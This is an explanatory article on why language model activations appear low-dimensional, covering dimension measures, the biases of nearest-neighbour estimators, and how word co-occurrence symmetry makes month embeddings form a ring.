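# Where low-dimensional structure in language model representations comes from

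## What does it mean for a language model's representations to be low-dimensional?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of one. To compute these probabilities, the network turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and updates that vector at each layer. The vector for one token position at one layer is called an activation. Many researchers say "representation" instead, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the two words interchangeably.

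These vectors have 896 numbers in Alibaba's smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 4,096 in its Qwen 3 8B, according to a table of open models in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). A vector of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,096 axes, so 4,096 is the ambient dimension of that model's activations. The points that real text produces need not fill this space. They might lie near a flat sheet, along a curve, or in a narrow bundle pointing one way. Researchers have linked all three arrangements to low dimension, but each can occur without the others.

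### One token on its way through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, and most of those that generate text are decoder-only, which means each position can use information from earlier positions but not later ones. An example is Qwen 3 8B, which has 36 layers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, processing a prompt that ends in "Monday".

The model first looks up "Monday" in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "Monday" is the same in every sentence. It becomes the starting value of a running vector at that word's position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each block adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the residual stream equals the original embedding plus all block outputs so far.

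Each layer contains an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Most models apply layer normalisation to the input of each block. This subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. A common variant, RMSNorm, omits the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. According to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), the older research models Pythia and GPT-2 normalise before each block, while Olmo 3 normalises after it.

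Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query vector from the "Monday" position and a key vector from every position up to and including that one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the number of coordinates in the key, which gives every position a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that the results are positive weights that sum to 1. At position i the head then outputs

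output_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} a_ij · x_j W_V W_O

where a_ij is the weight on position j, x_j is the vector at position j, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices. W_V shrinks the vector to the head's own size, often 64 or 128 numbers, and W_O expands it again to full length. A single head can therefore add to the residual stream only within a subspace of 64 or 128 directions. The block adds up the outputs of all its heads, of which Qwen 3 8B has 32 per layer.

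The MLP processes each position separately. In its plain form, it multiplies that position's vector by one matrix to get a longer vector (12,288 numbers in Qwen 3 8B), applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 4,096 numbers.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final vector with a column is that token's logit, a raw score. Softmax turns the 151,936 logits, which all depend on the same 4,096 numbers, into probabilities. Some current models depart partly from this design. Qwen 3.5 combines attention with recurrent layers, and some of Olmo 3's attention layers cover only a sliding window of recent tokens, as *ArchSpace* (2026) notes.

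The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights. They start as random values, and pretraining adjusts them over a huge body of text so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its open model of the same name on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained weights further on a much smaller, selected set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, these are typically instructions with example answers. Other forms train on human preferences between answers, or on rewards for answers that a program can check.

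### Directions and coordinates

A set of points can have a different intrinsic dimension from its linear dimension. For example, a circle in a 4,096-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single number, the angle, locates any point on it. Its linear dimension is 2, because it takes two perpendicular directions to contain it. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, use the same example for brain recordings, where the linear dimension is called the "embedding dimension". Bending the ring out of its plane raises the linear dimension to three or more but leaves the intrinsic dimension at 1. They report that in mice, the activity of the cells that track head direction lies on a ring so twisted that it extends along many directions. Language models also have rings, for instance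 for the days of the week.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point on the set that the activations occupy, which may be curved. Linear dimension is the number of orthogonal directions needed to account for most of the activations' variance. The threshold for "most" is a convention. Neuroscientists often use 80%, while *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) uses 99%.

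In practice, the linear dimension is much larger than the intrinsic dimension. Lee and colleagues measured both on the same activations in Pythia models of several sizes, and found an intrinsic dimension on the order of ten and a linear dimension on the order of a thousand. The linear dimension grew in proportion to the length of the activation vector, while the intrinsic dimension barely changed. A model's activations can therefore spread over many directions while varying in only a few ways.

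A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension up close, as a curve looks like a line and a sphere looks like a plane. Activations fit this description only roughly. A vocabulary is finite, so the vectors at the embedding layer are isolated points with no curve between them. For activations deeper in the network, *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that if each is a sum of a few concept vectors, they form a stratified set, whose pieces meet at sharp edges like the walls of a honeycomb. An activation manifold, and its intrinsic dimension, is therefore an approximation at some chosen scale. Researchers usually estimate the intrinsic dimension from distances between near neighbours, a method that has its own faults.

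### Counting directions by their variance

Linear measures all start from the covariance matrix of a set of activations, which holds, for every pair of coordinates, the average product of their deviations from the mean. Its eigenvectors are the principal components. The first is the direction along which the activations spread most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those before it. The eigenvalue λ_i is the variance along component i, and dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that component's share of the variance, p_i.

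One can count the components needed to reach 99%, but a threshold treats a direction just above the line and one just below it quite differently. Two softer counts avoid this:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

participation ratio = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i² = 1 / Σ p_i²

If k directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, both formulas return k. Adding one more direction with a tiny variance raises the ordinary rank of the matrix by 1, but the participation ratio barely changes, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out.

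Suppose four directions hold shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the variance. The entropy of these shares is about 0.94 (0.250 from the large share plus 0.691 from the three small ones), and its exponential gives an effective rank of about 2.56. The squares of the shares sum to 0.52, and the reciprocal gives a participation ratio of about 1.92. Reaching 99% of the variance takes all 4 directions. The effective rank is higher than the participation ratio because entropy gives more weight to the tail of small eigenvalues, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also notes. This difference matters for language models because their spectra have long tails.

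The effective rank is also called RankMe, but papers compute it differently, so their values aren't always directly comparable. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses covariance eigenvalues, as above. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the name, normalises the singular values of the data matrix instead. For centred data, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the values more even, which raises the effective rank of the same four directions to about 3.58.

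None of these linear measures detects curvature. For points spaced evenly around a circle, the effective rank and the participation ratio both equal 2, although the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. Effective rank can even rise while intrinsic dimension falls, as it does with increasing network depth in *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models encode short and long time horizons.

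### Anisotropy

A set of vectors is isotropic if it is spread evenly across all directions and anisotropic if it is not. Researchers have measured this in two ways, which can give different results.

One measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors from an isotropic distribution centred on the origin (one spread equally in every direction) have a cosine similarity close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/64. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares transformers with this kind of baseline and finds average cosine similarities far above it.

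The other way uses the covariance. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, call a distribution isotropic when its variance is the same in every direction, and they object to the cosine measure because it mostly reflects where the centre of the data lies. For example, suppose a cloud of points has variance 1 in each of 1,000 directions and its centre is 316 units from the origin. A typical point is only about 32 units from the centre, so all the points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, and their average cosine is about 0.99. The cloud is still isotropic by the variance definition. Subtracting the mean lowers the average cosine to 0 without changing the cloud's shape.

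| Set of points | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment centred on the origin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circle centred on the origin | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The same circle, far from the origin | 1 | 2 | near 1 |
| Round cloud in 1,000 directions, centred on the origin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The same cloud, 316 units away | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.99 |

Average cosine is therefore not evidence of how many dimensions the representations occupy. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) uses "anisotropy" for both the average cosine and the share of variance along the top component. Only the variance share, which would be 0.7 in the four-direction example, is directly related to linear dimension.

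### Which vectors?

The measured dimension of a model's representations depends on which activations are included. One option is to use the tokens of a single prompt, but the vectors for fifty tokens, once centred, can span at most 49 dimensions, however wide the model. Li and colleagues and Lee and colleagues instead take the last token from each of many text sequences. In a decoder, only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, so its vector is the natural summary of the prompt. Razzhigaev and colleagues pool tokens from Wikipedia in batches of at least 4,096.

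In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) show how much the choice matters. They always measured 10,000 activations, each for the last word of a passage, but varied the number of distinct nouns among those words from one noun in 10,000 contexts to 10,000 nouns in one context each. The estimated intrinsic dimension shifted between a low range and a high one. Activations of the same word cluster together, so when a word occurs often in the sample, a point's neighbours are other uses of that word, and the estimate describes how context changes the word's activations. When each word is rare in the sample, the neighbours are activations of different words, and the estimate describes how the vocabulary is laid out.

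The number of distinct words in each sample can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. In Qwen 3 8B, nouns had a higher estimated intrinsic dimension than prepositions when the noun sample contained more than 2,600 distinct words and the preposition sample about 43. When each sample contained 25 words with 400 uses of each, prepositions had the higher estimate.

### Activations and weights

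Everything so far concerns activations, which a model computes anew for each input. A model's weights, which stay fixed while it runs, can also be low-dimensional, but in a separate sense. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses RankMe for representations and a different measure, stable rank, for weight matrices. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies the participation ratio to both, but the two results still measure different things.

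For fine-tuning, the question is whether the change in the weights is low-dimensional. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-1 change to it takes only two vectors, u and v, or 8,192 numbers. For any input x, this change adds u times the dot product of v and x to the matrix's output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing the original matrix and learning a low-rank correction to it.

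Low-dimensional structure in a model's weights does not imply low-dimensional structure in its representations, or vice versa. A full-rank matrix can map a circle to an ellipse, which still has intrinsic dimension 1. A rank-1 change to a weight matrix in an early layer changes that matrix's output along only one direction, but later nonlinear blocks can spread the effect over many. Research on fine-tuning also uses "intrinsic dimension" for the smallest number of trainable parameters, in a restricted subspace, that reaches a set share of full fine-tuning's performance. That quantity is a property of weights, and calling it "fine-tuning dimension" avoids confusion.

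### Candidate causes

Activations could be low-dimensional for several reasons. The text may already have low-dimensional structure, both in its word statistics and in the organisation of what it describes, such as the cycle of the year or the geography of the world. The next-token prediction objective, or the optimiser used to train on it, may favour compact representations. Some computations may need representations with particular shapes. The architecture may also impose structure regardless of the training data, most likely through attention and layer normalisation. These causes can act together, so separating them requires experiments that change one and hold the others fixed, for instance by scrambling the text or leaving the weights untrained.

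## How few dimensions are there, and can the measurements be trusted?

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of language model activations commonly fall between about 5 and 40, although the activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Most of these estimates come from three related estimators, which infer the dimension from the distances between each activation and its nearest neighbours. Activations only partly satisfy the estimators' assumptions, and the estimates depend heavily on the sample.

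### From distances to a dimension

All three estimators rely on how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a flat sheet, it multiplies the number by 4, and on a d-dimensional set by 2^d. This growth doesn't depend on how many coordinates the surrounding space has, so the estimators can detect a two-dimensional sheet inside a 4,096-dimensional space, as long as the sheet is nearly flat over the distances measured.

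In 2004, Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel built a maximum-likelihood estimator on this idea. For an activation x, it uses the distances T_1, T_2, …, T_k to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order. It assumes that the points follow a Poisson process, meaning they fall independently and at random, with constant density within the neighbourhood. The derivation has three steps.

1. Draw a ball around x that just reaches the k-th neighbour. The other k − 1 neighbours lie inside it, and the chance that any one of them lies within a fraction u of the radius is u^d.
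2. The corresponding probability density is d·u^(d−1). The log-likelihood of the observed fractions u_j = T_j / T_k is therefore (k − 1) ln d + (d − 1) Σ ln u_j.
3. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable:

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j=1}^{k−1} ln(T_k / T_j) ]^(−1)

The estimate is the reciprocal of the average log ratio. If the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the average log ratio is 0.79 and the estimate is 1.3. If they lie at 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1, the average log ratio is 0.059 and the estimate is 17. The estimate is therefore high when the neighbours are all about equally far away. Researchers combine the estimates for all the points, often by averaging their reciprocals and inverting the result.

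TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017, uses only the first two neighbours. Under the same assumptions, the logarithm of T_2 / T_1 averages 1/d, so the estimate is again the reciprocal of an average log ratio, this time taken over the whole sample. The small neighbourhoods make TwoNN less sensitive to curvature and changes in density. But when the estimate is 20, the second neighbour is on average only about 5% farther away than the first, and if it were 4% farther, the estimate would be about 25.

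Gride, from Francesco Denti and colleagues (2022), compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th. A ball must double in volume to hold twice as many points, so in d dimensions the ratio of their distances clusters around 2^(1/d), or about 1.035 when d is 20. The estimate has no simple formula, so software searches for the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. Repeating the search with more distant pairs estimates the dimension at increasingly large scales. With the first and second neighbours, Gride is the same as TwoNN.

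### Typical estimates

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) applied all three estimators to 28 open-weight models from families including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral, Phi and Gemma. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, news topics, cause and effect, sentiment and grammar, and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. The estimates mostly lay between 5 and 37, while the activations had between 768 and 4,096 coordinates. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the estimate at the last layer.

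*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) instead used ordinary text, running six models on Wikipedia passages and recording the activations at every token position, about 1,800 vectors per layer. The table gives the highest estimate in any layer after the embedding layer.

| Model | Coordinates | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
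| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

The TwoNN peaks barely change as model width nearly triples. The maximum-likelihood peaks are 4 to 8 dimensions higher and rise somewhat with width, so the choice of estimator affects the estimate more than the choice of model does, even on identical activations.

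The agreement across models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all six samples were equally small. In 20 dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a million (2^20) times as many points. With 1,800 activations, even the nearest neighbours are far apart, so the estimate describes the set at a coarse scale.

It is also unclear what a low estimate means for a model's abilities. Joshi and colleagues found that Llama models with lower last-layer estimates tended to be more accurate, but the strength of this relationship varied widely between datasets. The relationship disappeared when they looked at all the models that beat the baseline accuracy.

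### When the assumptions fail

Two of the estimators fail even on a simple curve. In *IDEST*, a study of vision models, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 evenly spaced points along a helix, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. As they added points, the maximum likelihood estimate did not converge to 1, and the TwoNN estimate diverged to infinity. Both estimators assume that points follow a Poisson process, which would leave gaps of very different sizes along the curve. When points are evenly spaced, each point's first and second neighbours are almost the same distance away, so the log of the ratio of those distances is close to 0 and its reciprocal, on which the estimate is based, is very large.

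Mordacq and colleagues recovered the correct dimension with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines between points that connects them all. For n points on a d-dimensional set, the tree's total length grows in proportion to n^((d−1)/d) as n increases, so d can be calculated from the growth rate. For a curve, d is 1 and the exponent is 0, because adding more points along the curve barely lengthens the tree.

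Noise also inflates the estimates. Chun and colleagues generated synthetic data of known dimension, added independent noise to every coordinate, and found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension. Noise spreads points in every direction and dominates at the short distances TwoNN uses. A language model with fixed weights has no measurement noise, but small variations along many directions can affect the nearest neighbours in the same way.

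When the true dimension is high, estimators make the opposite error. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested the maximum likelihood and TwoNN estimators on datasets of known dimension and found that both estimates fell further below the true dimension as it increased. Researchers have long known about this bias and often treat an estimate as a lower bound, then compare layers or models on the assumption that the bias is similar in each.

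### Whose neighbours?

Osman and colleagues found that the comparison between nouns and prepositions reverses depending on the number of distinct words, and they derived where the reversal should occur.

Suppose a sample holds N activations of n different words, with m = N/n activations for each word. Gride at scale k compares the distances to neighbours k/2 and k. If activations of the same word cluster together, there are three cases:

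- When k is below m, both neighbours can be other uses of the same word, and the estimate reflects context.
- When k is at least m but k/2 is still below it, the nearer neighbour can be the same word while the farther one must be a different word. The estimate mixes two structures.
- When k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must be different words, and the estimate reflects the layout of the vocabulary.

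The change therefore begins at n = N/k distinct words, which is about 78 words with 10,000 activations and k = 128. The unmatched noun sample was far above this threshold and the preposition sample was below it, so the noun estimate measured the layout of the noun vocabulary, while the preposition estimate measured the effect of context. In the matched samples, both estimates measured the effect of context.

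Osman and colleagues tested the formula at six scales, from k = 16 to k = 512. When they plotted the estimates against k/m, the six curves overlapped and all rose at the predicted point. The threshold held in eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and also appeared with the maximum-likelihood estimator. The assumption about clustering holds best in early and middle layers, where nearly all of an activation's closest neighbours are the same word. In the last layers of Qwen 3 8B, that share fell to between 20% and 40% for the most varied samples.

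Below the threshold, adding distinct nouns lowered the estimate because each noun then had fewer activations, but above the threshold it raised the estimate, which levelled off at several thousand.

The headline figures come from different parts of this range. The arithmetic prompts in Joshi and colleagues' study all end with "A:", so every last-token activation comes from the same token and the estimate reflects only the effect of context. Multiple-choice prompts that share a template probably have the same effect. Mabrok recorded activations at every position in running text, which mixes very common words with words that occur once. Even if both studies estimated 20 dimensions, they might not be measuring the same kind of structure.

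### Can the dimension rise from one layer to the next?

Many studies find that the estimated dimension increases over the early layers of a network. Schulte and Rügamer found the same increase in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using the Gride estimator on 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. They also proved a theorem which, they argue, implies that the true dimension cannot increase.

The theorem concerns the pointwise dimension, which all three estimators target. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a random activation falls within distance r of x. The pointwise dimension at x is the limit of ln μ(B(x, r)) / ln r as r shrinks to zero. If the probability grows like r^d, this limit is d.

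A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that two outputs are never more than L times as far apart as their inputs. Linear maps, the usual activation functions, residual additions and normalisation layers all have this property. Attention has it only when its inputs stay within a bounded region. The proof compares a small ball before the layer with a ball after it. Every point within r of x lands within Lr of f(x), so the second ball holds at least as much probability as the first. Writing μ′ for the distribution after the layer, taking logarithms and dividing by ln(Lr), which is negative when r is small enough, gives

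ln μ′(B(f(x), Lr)) / ln(Lr) ≤ ln μ(B(x, r)) / (ln L + ln r)

As r approaches zero, ln L becomes negligible compared with ln r. The left side then approaches the dimension after the layer and the right side approaches the dimension before it, so the layer cannot increase the dimension.

This is a serious problem for image networks. Each layer's representation of an image is a function of the previous layer's, yet the estimates rise in ResNet-34, even among images of a single category, so they cannot be following the pointwise dimension there, even with a constant bias.

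The argument is weaker for the last token of a prompt, because its activation at one layer depends on the activations at all earlier positions in the layer below as well as its own. The theorem limits the dimension of the whole sequence of activations, but the dimension of the last token's activations can grow as attention brings in information from other positions. For example, if every prompt ends in "A:" and the model adds no position vectors, the last-token activations are identical at the embedding layer, so any variation at later layers must come from other positions.

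Schulte and Rügamer's second argument applies to every layer of a language model. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many finite prompts, so a model that always gives the same activation for the same prompt can produce only countably many activations. Any countable set has a pointwise dimension of 0. Strictly speaking, then, the intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is 0, and any estimate of 20 is wrong.

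Both results concern infinitely small distances. A thousand dots printed around a circle also have dimension zero, but at distances larger than the gaps between them they look like a curve. The dimension of interest in a language model is likewise measured at a finite scale, where a Lipschitz layer can raise it. For example, a ribbon 1 metre long and 1 millimetre wide is effectively a line at a scale of 10 centimetres. Stretching its width a thousandfold is a Lipschitz map with L = 1,000, and it turns the ribbon into a square, which is two-dimensional at the same scale. The pointwise dimension is 2 both before and after the stretch, but the ln L in the proof is not negligible when r is 10 centimetres.

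So the theorem does not show that finite-scale estimates are meaningless. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimension, which goes too far if they mean finite-scale estimates as well. The theorem does limit how to interpret a rise in the estimate. A layer that raises it has enlarged variation that was already present at a smaller scale, or brought variation in from other tokens, without creating new degrees of freedom.

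### What makes the estimates rise

Schulte and Rügamer also looked for the cause of the rise in their three language models and found that the distances between activations grow from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to the 1st, 2nd, 32nd and 64th neighbours all grow by about the same amount, so the ratios move towards 1 and the estimates go up. The number of coordinates cannot explain this, because it is 4,096 at every layer. Nor can average cosine similarity, which stays near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.

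The activation vectors get longer with depth, in a pattern similar to that of the distances. But multiplying every activation by the same factor leaves all the ratios unchanged, so growth affects the estimate only if it is uneven across directions. They therefore examined the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, whose exponential is the effective rank. Across the layers of all three models, the entropy curve closely resembles the Gride curve, rising steeply in the early layers and falling later. They conclude that the estimates mainly reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. Similar resemblances appeared in convolutional networks and vision transformers.

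The evidence is a resemblance between curves, without an experiment that changed the spectrum to see whether the estimate of intrinsic dimension changed too. The two measures also cannot be interchangeable, because linear dimension grew with width in Lee and colleagues' Pythia models, while intrinsic dimension hardly did. The resemblance is therefore a reason to doubt explanations of layer-by-layer changes in intrinsic dimension that ignore the spectrum, but it does not show that intrinsic dimension and effective rank measure the same thing.

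### Small samples and linear dimension

Measures based on eigenvalues need no assumptions about neighbours, but they too are biased in small samples. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derived an approximate rule. With P inputs, Q recorded neurons and a true participation ratio γ,

average of 1/γ_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

The rule assumes that P, Q and γ are all large and that the activation vectors have similar lengths. In a language model, researchers can record every coordinate, so they only need to correct the estimate for the limited number of inputs. If the true participation ratio is 200, a sample of 100 prompts gives an estimate of about 67, and a sample of 10,000 gives about 196.

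The bias arises because the formula averages products over pairs of inputs, including pairs of an input with itself. Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over distinct inputs. They tested the correction on the last-token activations of a Llama 3 model for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual formula severely underestimated the dimension, although it preserved the broad pattern across layers. The corrected value stayed almost constant as the sample shrank.

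They also adapted the corrected formula to measure dimension within a small ball around each point. On the noisy synthetic data that misled TwoNN, this local version's estimate came close to the true dimension as the ball shrank.

### Is the set smooth?

A dimension estimator returns a number for any set of points, even if they don't lie near a smooth surface. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested token embeddings for this smoothness. According to Mabrok, its statistical tests showed that the raw embeddings do not fit a manifold well, or even a fibre bundle, which is a looser structure that attaches a copy of one space to each point of another. The result applies to the vectors in the embedding matrix, before any layer has processed them.

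Mabrok argues that the later layers organise activations onto a smooth manifold. He cites the low dimension estimates from layer 1 onwards and his finding that only about 0.001% of the variance in small neighbourhoods lies outside a flat subspace. The low estimates do not establish smoothness, because the estimators assume locally even density on a manifold and do not test for it. The flatness result depends on how many neighbours he used and how many directions he kept, because any k points fit exactly into a flat subspace of k − 1 dimensions. Low dimension estimates also cannot show whether activations beyond the embedding layer would pass tests like those of Robinson and colleagues.

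### What "low-dimensional" can safely mean

A model can use information from more than 20 directions even when its representations have an intrinsic dimension of 20. Li and colleagues tested a related idea by removing directions from the representations of Pythia-1B and measuring its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with four options each. The intact model scored 0.838. When they kept only the 10 principal directions with the most variance, accuracy fell to 0.225, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Removing the top directions and keeping the rest reduced accuracy only slightly, so the model must have relied on the many directions with little variance.

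A low estimate supports only the claim that, for a given sample and at a given distance between neighbours, activations spread out as they would on a set with few coordinates. That set may be curved and extend along hundreds of directions. Comparing two estimates requires samples of the same size, the same scale k and a similar number of uses of each word. Even then, a difference of a few dimensions may come from the estimator. Claims that activations are concentrated in a few directions need a linear measure such as effective rank, computed from a sample much larger than the estimated dimension.

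The shapes that researchers find for particular concepts are more reliable than dimension estimates based on nearest neighbours, because researchers can test them directly. For example, a researcher can predict that the seven days of the week form a ring, then plot their activations to check.

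## How do patterns in text produce circles, curves and maps?

A passage that mentions December is more likely than chance to mention January or skiing, and less likely to mention the beach. Text therefore reflects how concepts are organised, such as the cycle of the year or the geography of a country, before any model has learned from it. This organisation is called a semantic prior. Some authors use the term for the same organisation after pretraining has built it into a model's weights, where it is available for new tasks.

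The best evidence that such patterns can produce rings like the one for the days of the week comes from word embeddings, which are far simpler than language models. A word embedding gives each word one vector, which is the same in every sentence. The geometry of these vectors follows almost entirely from how often words appear near each other, and for some groups of words researchers can work out the shape by hand.

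### From word counts to vectors

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, is the best-known method for training word embeddings. It raises the dot product of two words' vectors when the words appear near each other in the corpus, and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. It has no attention or layers, so it can learn only from how often pairs of words co-occur.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which vectors this produces. They replaced word2vec's logarithmic loss with a polynomial approximation. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j co-occur, P_i the frequency of word i, and s the dot product of the two vectors. The loss for the pair is then

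P_ij (s²/4 − s) + P_i P_j (s²/4 + s)

The first term favours a high dot product for pairs that occur in the text, and the second favours a low one for pairs that chance alone would produce. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the ideal dot product:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

These values form the co-occurrence matrix M. An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, about 0.67 if they appear together twice as often, and −2 if they never do. Moderate entries are close to the pointwise mutual information, ln(P_ij / (P_i P_j)), which is 0.69 for words that appear together twice as often as expected by chance.

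A vocabulary has far more words than the vectors have coordinates, so the dot products cannot match every entry of M. If training gives every pair equal weight, the total loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the summed squared differences between the dot products and M. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem gives the best solution for vectors with d coordinates, provided the d largest eigenvalues are not negative:

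coordinate μ of word i = √λ_μ · φ_μ(i)

Here φ_μ is the eigenvector of M with the μ-th largest eigenvalue, λ_μ, and has one entry for each word in the vocabulary. Rotating all the vectors together makes no difference, since it leaves their dot products unchanged.

Word2vec does not weight all pairs equally, so the evidence linking it to this formula is empirical. After training on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model closely matched word2vec in the features it learned and its benchmark scores. Each of its leading directions corresponded to a recognisable topic. Starting from very small vectors, the model learned these directions one at a time, beginning with the one that had the largest eigenvalue.

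### Why the months form a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) computed M from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, counting pairs of words up to 16 words apart. They found that the entry for two months depends mainly on how far apart the months are, so the entry for January and February is about the same as the entry for November and December. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount barely changes the entry.

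The twelve-by-twelve block of M for the months is then circulant, which means that each row repeats the row above it, shifted one place. Waves are eigenvectors of any such matrix. To see why, write C(s) for the entry of two months s apart, and take a vector whose value for month j is cos(2πj/12). Multiplying it by the matrix gives, for month j,

Σ_s C(s) cos(2π(j + s)/12) = [Σ_s C(s) cos(2πs/12)] · cos(2πj/12)

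The cosine of a sum expands into a cosine term and a sine term, and the sine terms cancel because C is the same s months forwards and s months backwards. The bracket does not depend on j, so the result is the original wave times a number, its eigenvalue. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Waves that complete two, three or more cycles per year work in the same way, and the vector for month j, measured from the average of the twelve, becomes

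√(2/12) · [√λ₁ cos(2πj/12), √λ₁ sin(2πj/12), √λ₂ cos(4πj/12), √λ₂ sin(4πj/12), …]

The first two coordinates trace a circle, with the months in calendar order. The next two go round twice a year, so they put January and July at the same point. In a three-dimensional plot, this twice-yearly cycle bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp.

How strongly the ring bends depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with the interval. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential fits well. If the year runs from x = −1 to x = 1, the entry for two months Δx apart is proportional to exp(−|Δx|/σ), plus smaller terms for the same months in earlier and later years. In the limit of many evenly spaced dates, the squared amplitude of the n-th pair of waves is

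a_n² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

With σ = 1, co-occurrence falls by a factor of e over half a year, and the squared amplitudes for all n add up to 0.313. This gives the following shares.

| Cycles per year | Squared amplitude | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.049 | 16% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 7% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.013 | 4% | 86% |

With only twelve points, the exact formula puts 61% and 17% of the variance in the first two pairs. The variance is spread more evenly when co-occurrence falls faster. At σ = 0.1, a decay over about 18 days, the first circle accounts for only 20% of it.

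The ring's intrinsic dimension is 1, but its linear dimension can be large. At σ = 1, reaching 80% of the variance takes six directions, and reaching 99% takes about 130.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The average value for each interval accounted for 87% of the variation among individual pairs of months. The first four principal components of the embeddings matched the predicted waves with an average cosine of 0.96 per month, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

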